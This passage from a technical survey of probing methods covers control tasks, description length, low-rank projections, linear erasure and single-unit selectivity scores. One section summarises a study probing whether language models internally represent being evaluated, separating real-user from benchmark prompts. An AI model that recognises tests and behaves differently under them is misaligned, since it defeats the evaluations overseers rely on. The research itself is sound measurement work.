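where $c$ is the simpler function. For parts of speech, their estimates for BERT beat this baseline in only five of eleven languages. The result supports Hewitt and Liang's worry, even though Pimentel and colleagues reject their remedy, because it suggests that most of what a probe needs for this task is the word itself.

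Another objection is that the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that prompts a language model reached 74.48% on random tags. This made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on word identity rather than grammar, and the representation may encode word identity very well.

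Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this. Linear probes scored 97.2% on the real tags from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from its second. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control scores of 71.2% and 65.2%, so the second layer had higher selectivity despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang infer that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

A control task only helps if it tests for the shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Patches from early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes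 beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

Unrelated photographs may contain nothing that recurs as words do in text, in which case the probe has nothing to memorise and its held-out accuracy on random labels will be at chance. Random labels become useful again when the real label is a coarse category. Someone probing for "animal" could give the same random label to every photograph of a species or kind of object, and check how easily the probe learns that grouping.

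### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Imagine a sender who has the activations and labels for $n$ inputs, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a model, at $\log_2 C$ bits each. Both then fit the same probe to those examples, and the sender uses its probabilities to encode the next block of labels, where a label with probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue until they reach $t_S = n$. The total is the online code length:

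$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after fitting on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose there are ten classes and 1,000 labels, split into blocks that end at labels 100, 500 and 1,000. Encoding the first block takes 332 bits. If a probe on layer A then uses 0.5 bits per label in the second block and 0.3 in the third, the total is 682 bits. If a probe on layer B uses 2 bits per label in the second block and also 0.3 in the third, the total is 1,282 bits. Testing only the final probes would give both layers the same score, but the labels are much easier to learn from layer A.

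Voita and Titov compared accuracy with code length on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random tags. On ELMo's word embeddings, which don't depend on context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Yet the code for the random tags was much longer, 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy ranked the real and random tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Changing the random seed could also change which of ELMo's upper two layers had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

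They also tried a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes gave the same results on the main comparisons.

Description length is useful for detecting high scores that required a lot of data or a large probe. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it. Description lengths are harder to compare across studies than bits of mutual information, since a larger dataset or a different learning algorithm changes the total.

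### Untrained networks

A probe can also score well because the network's architecture, rather than its training, has made the class easier to read. Alain and Bengio found this in a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. Before the network was trained, the probe's test error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Random weights followed by a ReLU can happen to produce useful features, like those of the two units designed for the cat-and-dog example.

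To find out what training contributed, researchers run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe on it predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. When the probe had a hidden layer, the untrained network scored slightly higher than the trained layer, at 97.1% against 97.0%.

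The linear probe's selectivity suggests that training did teach the second layer something about parts of speech. It was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so Hewitt and Liang argue that more of the untrained network's score came from the probe recognising words. Voita and Titov also found a difference between trained and random weights when they measured code length. On their larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% for ELMo's first contextual layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights, but the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one.

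Both baselines kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so they measure what training added in the layers above. For an image classifier, the corresponding choice is whether to randomise the whole network or only the layers after some point.

### Random directions

An even simpler baseline replaces the fitted direction with a random one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used it in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a study of whether models represent that they are being tested. They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then used the direction of that average to separate ordinary user prompts from prompts in an honesty benchmark.

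In all six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions averaged about 0.5 in every layer, which Heidari and colleagues take as evidence that the separation is specific to their direction. But the average would be 0.5 even if most random directions separated the prompts well, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, and a random direction is equally likely to point either way. The small variation of the scores around 0.5 is better evidence.

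The baseline of random directions was more informative in the comparison between the probe's score for each prompt and how strongly the model's output mentioned being tested. For every model, the highest rank correlation in any layer was below 0.19. That peak is partly due to chance, because it is the highest value from many layers. In four of the six models, random directions reached a higher peak than the probe did.

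Random directions are a weak baseline, however. User prompts and benchmark prompts differ in subject, length and style, and a direction that tracks any of these could beat a random one. A direction fitted to another difference between the same prompts would be a stronger baseline.

### Training data and regularisation

The definition of usable information assumes we know the best reader in the family, but in practice we have one fitted to a limited sample. If the fit minimises the loss on that sample, the training score is too high on average. The held-out score is too low on average because the fitted reader is worse than the best one. Xu and colleagues prove that the training-sample estimate approaches the true value as the sample size $n$ grows, typically with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and that richer families of readers need more data.

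A linear probe can score much higher on its training images than on new ones. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object to a late layer of ResNet-50, training each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. The layer had far more activations per image than there were training images, and every probe classified its training images perfectly. Average accuracy on new images was 81%.

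The probes had no regularisation, which is usually a penalty that keeps the weights small. When the training images are perfectly separable, logistic regression without such a penalty has no finite solution, and the weights keep growing for as long as the optimiser runs. The probe's mistakes on new images become increasingly confident. Its accuracy may hardly change, but its held-out cross-entropy can grow without limit, so a score in bits depends heavily on regularisation and on when training stops. Different optimisers can also find different weight directions, even though the problem is convex, because many directions fit the training images perfectly.

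Hewitt and Liang tested several ways to restrict a probe. The table gives some of their part-of-speech results, in percent. Rank 10 means the linear probe can read the activations only through ten directions. Dropout randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, full rank | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
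| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same, with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe hardly affected accuracy on the real task but made memorising much harder. Dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, didn't help. Training on only 10% or 1% of the sentences also raised selectivity for parts of speech, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise each word. But the smaller samples greatly reduced accuracy at predicting which word another word depends on. A probe trained on too little data can therefore miss information that the layer encodes.

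### Features that merely accompany the class

*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives too much weight to high selectivity in taking it as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. Random labels remove every link between the activations and the property, including accidental ones. If most horses in a dataset stand on grass, a probe that detects grass will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

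Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much probes rely on such features. For example, after fitting a probe for horses, they collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly accepted. They then fitted a second probe to separate 50 of these from other images without horses. Across all 148 objects, the second probes were right 74% of the time on real test images, even though they had never been shown the object as a positive example. The standard probes were right 81% of the time. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

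Some of that similarity follows from the design, because the second probe's positive examples were images that scored highly on the first probe. The second probe would therefore tend to learn a similar direction, whatever the first probe detected. The 74% is still a strong reason not to treat a probe's accuracy as proof that it detects the object itself.

A correlated feature counts as class information. In a dataset where horses usually stand on grass, grass reduces uncertainty about whether a picture contains a horse, and an ideal observer would use it too. The score is misleading only if someone expects it to hold for pictures where horses stand elsewhere, and a held-out set from the same source can't test whether it does.

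Heidari and colleagues ran into this problem with Nemotron3-49B, one of their six models. When they averaged the probe's score over all the words in a prompt, the model's middle layers separated user prompts from benchmark prompts. But the orientation they had calibrated on mathematics and trivia benchmarks was backwards for the honesty benchmark. The AUROC there was about 0.3, which is worse than chance, although the activations still distinguished the two kinds of prompt.

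## How much class information survives in the best few linear directions?

A linear probe may use all $N$ dimensions of a layer, but the class information it uses might fit into far fewer. To test this, researchers choose $k$ directions, project the activations onto them and discard the rest. They replace the activation matrix $A$ with $AU$, where each of the $k$ columns of $U$ holds the weights of one direction. They optimise the projection $U$ to maximise some measure of class information.

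By the data processing inequality, a projection can't add information:

$$I(Y;U^\top H)\le I(Y;H)$$

for every $U$. The most that any $k$ directions can hold never falls as $k$ grows, and it reaches the layer's total at $k=N$ at the latest. The hard part is finding the best directions for a small $k$, and the common objectives can disagree about which they are.

### Fisher's discriminant ratio

Fisher's ratio is high for a direction along which the class means lie far apart while inputs of the same class stay close together. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activations of class $c$, and $\mu$ the average of the class means. The spread between classes and the spread within them are

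$$\Sigma_B=\frac1C\sum_c(\mu_c-\mu)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_W=\frac1C\sum_c\mathrm{Cov}(H\mid Y=c)$$

and the ratio for a direction $w$ is

$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top\Sigma_B\,w}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w}$$

To maximise it, we first rescale the activations so that the within-class spread is the same in every direction. The best direction is the one along which the rescaled class means vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves exactly, without the risk of stopping at a local maximum.

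At most $C-1$ directions are useful. The $C$ differences $\mu_c-\mu$ add up to zero, so each one is determined by the others, and together they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. With ten classes, nine directions capture every difference between the class means.

In the original cat-and-dog example, the first unit has a ratio of 0.375. The direction across the two rows has no within-class spread, so its ratio is infinite. An infinite ratio is correct here, but a layer with more units than inputs always has directions with no measured spread, because there are too few inputs to show it. Researchers therefore usually add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma_W$.

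The ratio does not measure class information in bits. If every class has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, the $C-1$ Fisher directions keep all the class information, but otherwise they may keep none. In the crossed arrangement, with the cats at two opposite corners of a square and the dogs at the other two, both class means are at the origin and the ratio is zero in every direction. Yet projecting onto the diagonal through the cats puts both dogs at 0 and the cats at 1.41 and −1.41, which separates the classes perfectly.

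### Probes of limited rank

A rank-$k$ probe reads the activations through $k$ directions and computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}(VU^\top h+b)$$

where $V$ has one row per class and one column per direction. The researcher picks $k$, starts with random values for $U$ and $V$, and adjusts both by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy. Repeating this for several values of $k$ gives a curve. On fresh inputs, the cross-entropy bound applies to the information in those $k$ directions, and so to the layer's total.

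$C-1$ directions are also always enough for a linear probe. Adding the same amount to every class score doesn't change the softmax output, so we can subtract the average row of a full probe's weight matrix from every row without changing its predictions. The rows then add up to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions.

Fewer directions are often enough. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe, for example, was almost as accurate on 45 tags as the full-rank one. Suppose each class occupies its own stretch of a single line, with its centre at $m_c$. A probe that gives class $c$ the score $2m_cx-m_c^2$ always picks the class whose centre is nearest to $x$, however many classes there are. Small projections are limited because the classes have to fit into less space without overlapping.

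However, the rank limit makes fitting harder, because the problem is no longer convex as it is for a full linear probe. Reversing the signs of both $U$ and $V$ gives exactly the same probe, but halfway between the two solutions all the weights are zero and the probe ignores its input.

### Maximising mutual information directly

Both of these objectives miss the difference between the crossed cats and dogs, from which the best linear probe also extracts no usable information. The mutual information between the class and the projection does detect it. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, used such an objective to find which image features make a brain cell fire, and called the resulting directions maximally informative dimensions. Their two classes were spike and no spike, and they used images instead of activations.

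Adapted to class labels, the method projects every input onto a candidate direction $w$ and makes a histogram of the positions, one for all inputs and one for each class. The information is the average divergence between them:

$$I(Y;w^\top H)=\sum_c p(c)\sum_x P_w(x\mid c)\log_2\frac{P_w(x\mid c)}{P_w(x)}$$

The search then moves $w$ in the direction that increases this value fastest and repeats. Sharpee and colleagues combined this with simulated annealing, which helps the search escape local maxima by sometimes accepting a step that lowers the information. It accepts such steps less often as the search goes on. If the best single direction falls short of the total by more than sampling error can explain, they search for the best pair, then the best three.

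In a test on a simulated cell that responds to two features, the best single direction held about 60% of the total information and the best pair about 90%, which matched the value for the true features. But a random direction often held as much as the best single one, because natural photographs are so strongly correlated. Activations are correlated too, so an optimised projection needs to be compared with random ones.

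Histograms become impractical beyond a few directions, because most of their cells are empty. Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald (2023), in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, train a Donsker–Varadhan critic instead. Their measure is the highest mutual information between $k$-dimensional projections of two variables:

$$\overline{\mathrm{SI}}_k(X;Y)=\sup_{U,V} I(U^\top X;V^\top Y)$$

$U$ and $V$ each have orthonormal columns. Class labels need no projection, so for a layer we would optimise only $U$. The projection becomes the first layer of the critic network, and gradient descent trains it together with the rest of the critic. If both variables are Gaussian, the best directions are those of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most correlated projections.

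Tsur and colleagues projected the top and bottom halves of MNIST digits onto directions chosen, without using the labels, to make the two projections as informative as possible about each other. A classifier given only the top half's projection recognised 27% of digits with one direction, 67% with eight and 79% with twenty. Canonical correlation analysis gave 26%, 55% and 70% with the same numbers of directions. Directions fitted to the labels could give higher accuracy.

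Almost any direction, like a single random tanh unit, gives every input in a finite dataset a different value. The mutual information estimate therefore depends on the width of the histogram bins or the limits of the critic, a drawback that the other two objectives lack.

### Why a search may understate the maximum

The search for directions may miss the best ones, so the information that a fitted projection carries on fresh inputs is only a lower bound on the most that any $k$ directions could carry. Tsur and colleagues name three sources of error in their estimator: the critic may be too simple, the sample is finite, and the optimiser may not find the best solution. Their theoretical guarantees cover only the first two.

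Sharpee and colleagues explain how a search can fail at the start. If the inputs are uncorrelated, a direction at right angles to the relevant ones has no information, and the slope of the information there is also zero. In a space of 1,000 dimensions with one relevant direction, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to it and holds on average about a thousandth of the information. Noise then dominates the slope, which gives the search little guidance. The starting point matters much less when the inputs are correlated.

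A search that misses the best directions lowers the score, but overfitting raises it, so the score on the fitting data may still overstate the maximum. Scoring on fresh inputs corrects for the overfitting but doesn't improve the directions found. Running the search from several starting points, including the Fisher directions, helps with that.

A rank-limited linear probe can't have a lower loss on the fitting data than the best full-rank one, which a convex optimiser can find. If a probe with five directions comes close to that loss, the search can't have missed another five that would fit the data much better.

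But a search can score well without finding the right direction. Near the maximum, information falls with the square of the error in the direction, so a moderate error has little effect on it. In one simulation by Sharpee and colleagues, the information hardly changed while the direction kept improving. Even with about 50,000 spikes, the final direction was about 23 degrees from the true one.

### How few directions hold grammatical information

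Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, searched for the smallest projection that keeps nearly all of a probe's accuracy. They used three tasks on the language models ELMo and BERT: naming a word's part of speech (45 tags), naming the grammatical relation between two linked words (45 relations), and deciding which word another word depends on. For every layer and task, they fitted a projection together with a probe with one hidden layer, trying each projection size from 1 to 32 directions and then 64, 128 and so on. They reported the smallest size whose accuracy on held-out words came within 0.05 of the best they reached for that layer.

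The table gives the number of directions, with the accuracy in brackets. Layer 0 holds each model's word embeddings.

| Layer | Part of speech | Relation | Which word it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo 0 | 6 (92%) | 5 (86%) | 11 (37%) |
| ELMo 1 | 5 (93%) | 3 (93%) | 13 (84%) |
| ELMo 2 | 6 (93%) | 4 (92%) | 21 (79%) |
| BERT 0 | 4 (81%) | 6 (83%) | 13 (60%) |
| BERT 1 | 5 (84%) | 6 (88%) | 17 (71%) |
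| BERT 4 | 6 (88%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (77%) |
| BERT 8 | 7 (88%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (81%) |
| BERT 12 | 10 (85%) | 6 (88%) | 20 (76%) |

These are small fractions of the 1,024 dimensions in ELMo and the 768 in BERT. The 45 tags never needed more than ten directions. Deeper layers of BERT needed more directions for parts of speech than early layers, although layer 8 also gave higher accuracy than the embeddings.

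The clustering of word representations doesn't fully explain the small numbers. When Hernandez and Andreas gave each word a random tag, the probe needed 256 directions in ELMo and between 26 and 256 in BERT. The exception was the control for the dependency task, which needed only 7 to 23. Hernandez and Andreas suspect this control was too easy because it had only three labels. In an untrained BERT, parts of speech were harder to predict and needed more directions, for example 14 instead of 5 in layer 1.

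A tolerance of five points is generous when accuracy is high. Restricting a linear probe on ELMo's first layer to three directions lowered its accuracy on grammatical relations from 96% to 91%, which more than doubled the errors. Three directions therefore hold most, but not all, of what a probe can use for this task. Linear probes generally did slightly worse than nonlinear ones, so some of the information within these small subspaces is nonlinear.

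Hernandez and Andreas also tested whether a few individual units would be enough. They took a ten-direction probe for BERT and switched off units one by one, each time choosing the unit whose removal hurt performance least. For parts of speech, they could reduce every layer from 768 units to 512 with little loss of accuracy. For grammatical relations, accuracy began to fall immediately. Staying within the tolerance took more than half of the units, compared with at most ten directions.

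The real gap is probably smaller. As they point out, a greedy search can miss a smaller set of units that works equally well, so their count is an upper bound on the number needed. They also didn't refit the probe after switching units off, and a new probe might have made better use of the remaining units. Sparse probes give a fairer comparison because they fit their weights to a small set of units.

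### Neural collapse and what remains after it

In the last hidden layer of an image classifier, there is a simpler reason why few directions are enough. If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the activations of each class shrink towards a single point. This is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure the shrinking as

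$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac1C\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is a pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only along the directions where the class means differ. This is Fisher's comparison upside down, and it falls towards zero during training.

The class means also spread out evenly. They become equally distant from their common centre, and the cosine between any two, measured from that centre, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. With ten classes, this puts every pair about 96 degrees apart. Such means span $C-1$ dimensions, so once the spread within classes is negligible, nearly all the variation in the layer lies in those dimensions.

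Collapse on the training images is weak evidence of collapse on new ones. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found collapse only on training data and another that found it on test images too. They also split each class of CIFAR-10 at random into two and trained on the resulting 20 labels. The training activations eventually formed 20 clusters, although there was no systematic difference between the two halves of each class.

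They also found that a collapsed layer keeps more information than the labels require. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures, its last layer collapsed into five clusters, but the two original classes still formed separate groups within each cluster, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

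To measure how much of the original distinction remained, they split each cluster in two with an algorithm that didn't use the original labels. They then fitted a linear probe to the new groups and matched the groups to the original classes in the way that gave the highest accuracy. The probe was over 93% accurate on the ten-class test set, close to the accuracy of a network trained on all ten labels. Knowing only the merged class would give 50% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, the layer holds at least 2.7 bits about the original class, while the five training labels carry only 2.3.

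A projection fitted to the five labels needs at most four directions, and it may discard the differences between airplanes and dogs. The number of directions needed to preserve a layer's class information therefore depends on which labels are used. Differences that are tiny compared with the distances between clusters can still hold a lot of information if a probe can rescale them.

### Removing the linear information

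Linear erasure removes the best directions and tests whether a new probe can still find the class. *Null It Out* (2020) does this by iterative nullspace projection. It fits a linear classifier, removes the directions that classifier uses from every activation, fits another classifier to what is left, and repeats until a new one does no better than guessing. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each carry part of the same information.

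For two classes, however, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to protect against linear classifiers. Removing a classifier's weight direction usually leaves some of the difference between the class means, which a classifier trained afterwards can use. Removing the direction of the mean difference makes the means equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches for gender in word embeddings. A single projection based on class means protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it disturbed other relations between words less.

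*LEACE* (2023) solves the general problem with a formula. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

$$r(h)=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\mu$ is now their mean. Reading from right to left, the formula rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, selects the part that covaries with the class ($P$), returns it to the original scale and subtracts it. Among all edits that consist of a linear map and a shift, this one removes the covariance with the class while changing the activations least, on average. For $C$ classes it removes at most $C-1$ directions.

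The guarantee holds because the class means are equal, so a linear probe's average score for each label is the same for every class of inputs. Because log loss is convex, replacing the scores within a class with their average can't increase the loss, so no linear probe beats one that ignores the activations. The linear usable information is therefore exactly zero on the data used for the edit, but the class means may differ slightly on new inputs.

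A nonlinear reader may still recover all the class information after *LEACE*. The crossed cats and dogs already have equal class means, so *LEACE*'s formula leaves them unchanged, and a reader that squares the position along the diagonal classifies them all correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* includes nonlinear probes in its evaluation to test for this. It also warns that the guarantee doesn't cover AUROC, which depends on rankings instead of average loss. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either, since a straight line still classifies three of the four crossed pictures correctly.

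### Does the network use the fitted directions?

To test whether BERT itself used the directions they had found, Hernandez and Andreas removed them from its last layer. They fitted a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of nouns, such as singular and plural, and a three-dimensional one for kinds of verbs. They then hid a noun or verb in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay" and had BERT fill the gap.

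Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for the noun that agrees with the verb but hardly changed its choice of verbs. Removing the verb subspace changed its choice of verbs but hardly affected its preference between nouns. BERT could still predict which part of speech belonged in the gap, as the total probability it gave to verbs fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace. That probability fell to 0.38 when iterative nullspace projection removed all linear information about verb types.

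General damage would not easily explain this result, because each subspace affected mainly its own kind of word. But the result only concerns the final step, in which BERT turns its last layer into word probabilities.

#### Probe weights and the direction of the signal

A probe's weights can be a poor guide to where the signal is. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues pointed out that decoders for brain recordings can give a large weight to a channel that carries no signal. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates this with two measurements. One equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the other is just the noise. Adding them recovers the quantity perfectly, so the best decoder gives both a weight of 1, even though the second measurement is unrelated to the quantity and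 only cancels the noise in the first.

Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the activations corrects for this:

$$a=\mathrm{Cov}(H)\,w$$

The result is the activation pattern, which shows how each unit varies with the probe's output. In the example, it is zero for the noise measurement. For Fisher's direction with two classes, the pattern points exactly along the difference between the class means.

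*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights, the activation pattern and the class-mean difference in 150 of its probes for successful patches. The activation pattern and the class-mean difference were almost identical, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the weights and the activation pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also changed more when the probe was fitted to a different subset of questions. These probes were trained with a penalty on large weights, so the low cosines show that a regularised probe can also point far from the signal.

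The paper therefore built its interventions from class means. For each question, it averaged the hidden states whose patches had led to the correct answer, subtracted half the average of those whose patches hadn't, and turned the model's state towards the result. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% in one model and from 52% to 86% in the other. But these directions came from states already known to produce the correct answer to that question, so they may have contained the answer. When the paper averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, the gain disappeared, although probes could separate the two kinds of state across questions.

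#### Low-variance directions

An unregularised probe has a further problem, which Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, study for probes that predict a number by least squares. They describe the activations along their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with each other. The weight on each direction $v$ is

$$w_v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(v,f)}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $f$ is the target, $\sigma_v^2$ the variance along $v$, $n$ the number of inputs and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on squared weights, known as ridge regression. Even a direction with no real relation to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt n$. Without a penalty, the probe divides this by $\sigma_v^2$ and gets a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt n)$. The less the activations vary along a direction, the larger its accidental weight.

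Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of 8,000 people. They took the activations for one person, replaced the component along the probe's direction with its value for another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the unregularised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best ridge penalty. A direction trained specifically to make the intervention work reduced the error to 6.4. This direction was 26 degrees from the ridge direction and 85 degrees from the unregularised one.

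This is partly because activations varied about 13 times less along the unregularised direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping values between people changed them much less. The probe's prediction is very sensitive to such small changes, but the network barely responds to them.

On Llama, a held-out test would have revealed the problem, because the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 on its fitting data to 0.38 on new prompts. The same test would not have revealed the problem in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the unregularised probe predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe. Interventions with the unregularised probe still had almost no effect. Over 90% of its squared weight was on one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, which is so small that it might be due to rounding errors.

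As the penalty grows, the ridge direction turns towards the covariance between the activations and the target, which for a two-class label is the class-mean difference. But the strongest penalty wasn't the best one for interventions on Llama, so the class-mean difference is not necessarily the direction a network uses. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by testing interventions. Their theory covers least-squares probes for continuous quantities, and they leave open whether it extends to the logistic probes researchers usually fit to class labels.

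## How much class information can be read from individual units?

A fitted direction can combine all the units in a layer, but reading units individually limits us to the network's own coordinates. Researchers care about individual units because one that signals a class by itself is easy to describe and switch off. How informative the units look depends partly on how we score them, and common scores can rank the same two units in opposite orders.

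### Scores for a single unit

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted the class selectivity index from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the inputs of each class. If $m_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean over all the other classes, the index is

$$\mathrm{SI}=\frac{m_{\max}-m_{\text{rest}}}{m_{\max}+m_{\text{rest}}}$$

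ReLU activations are never negative, so the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average activation in every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class.

A unit's mutual information with the class is $I(Y;T)$, where $Y$ is the class and $T$ is the unit's activation, sorted into bins so that it can't identify each input. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) uses only two bins, which for ReLU units means active or inactive. Finer bins hardly changed the results. With two bins, the mutual information is at most one bit. Binning can't add information, so apart from sampling error, the binned value is a lower bound on the unit's information about the class.

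We can also treat the unit as a classifier with a single threshold. Such a classifier can name at most two classes, one for each side of the threshold, so with ten balanced classes it is right at most 20% of the time. Detecting one class is a fairer task, but there plain accuracy is misleading, because a detector that never reports the class is right 90% of the time. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, use informedness instead:

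$$\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1$$

Recall is the share of a class's images for which the unit's activation is above a threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images for which it is below. A unit's maximum informedness is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and thresholds. It is 1 for a perfect detector and, with enough images, close to 0 for a unit that carries no class information.

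Two imaginary units show how much these scores can disagree. Suppose there are ten balanced classes and each unit's activation is either 1 or 0. One unit is active for every image of a single class and no others. The other is active for every image of five classes and no others, so its $m_{\text{rest}}$ is 4/9 and its index is (5/9)/(13/9), or 0.38.

| Score | Active for one class | Active for five classes |
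|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Maximum informedness | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Mutual information | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Accuracy at naming the class | 20% | 20% |

The single-class unit identifies the class when it is active, but nine times out of ten it is inactive and rules out only one class. The five-class unit always halves the number of candidate classes but never narrows them to one.

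Amjad and colleagues define another score that helps explain the disagreement. For each class, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unit's activations on that class and its activations on all inputs. The average of these divergences is the mutual information, which therefore depends on every class. The maximum, which they call KL selectivity, depends only on the class with the largest divergence. It is 3.32 bits for the single-class unit and 1 bit for the five-class unit.

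Another weakness of the selectivity index is that it uses only averages. A unit whose activation is always 1 for the first class, 2 for the second and so on up to 10 identifies every class, yet its index is only 0.33. A unit that is active only for one in a hundred images of a single class has an index of 1 but carries about 0.003 bits of class information. The index also depends on where zero lies. If a unit's activation is 1 for one class and 0 for all others, adding 1 to every activation lowers its index from 1 to 0.33 without changing its information.

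Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization, which standardises each unit's activations during training. Batch normalization lowered the selectivity of the feature maps but raised their mutual information with the class. Someone using only the index might therefore conclude that the units had lost class information.

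### Are selective units good detectors?

Gale and colleagues compared several of these scores on units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Precision is the percentage of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one category, and earlier work had called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 75%. Gale and colleagues found that both precision and the selectivity index overstated how selective units were. Even the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. The same was true of units in the networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had described as object detectors.

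Gale and colleagues used the 721,536 training photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, or about 720 per class. If a unit's top 60 images all come from one class, its precision is perfect, but it may still respond only weakly to the other 660 images in that class. A unit can also have a high selectivity index despite many false alarms. Suppose its activation is 1 for every image of its preferred class and for 10% of all other images, and 0 for the rest. Its index is 0.82, yet with 1,000 balanced classes, 99% of the images that activate it belong to other classes. Its informedness is also high, at 0.9, because informedness compares rates, not numbers of images. The false-alarm rates that Gale and colleagues also report are therefore useful.

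They conclude that these networks learn no object detectors in their hidden layers. Their case is stronger because they tested only correctly classified images, which should have made detectors easier to find. But separating one class from 999 others is a demanding standard, and a unit can fail to meet it and still carry plenty of class information, as the five-class unit does.

### Reading a few units together

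Identifying all ten classes takes nine single-class units but only four five-class units, if we choose the five-class units to split the classes as evenly as possible. The table shows the class information in bits.

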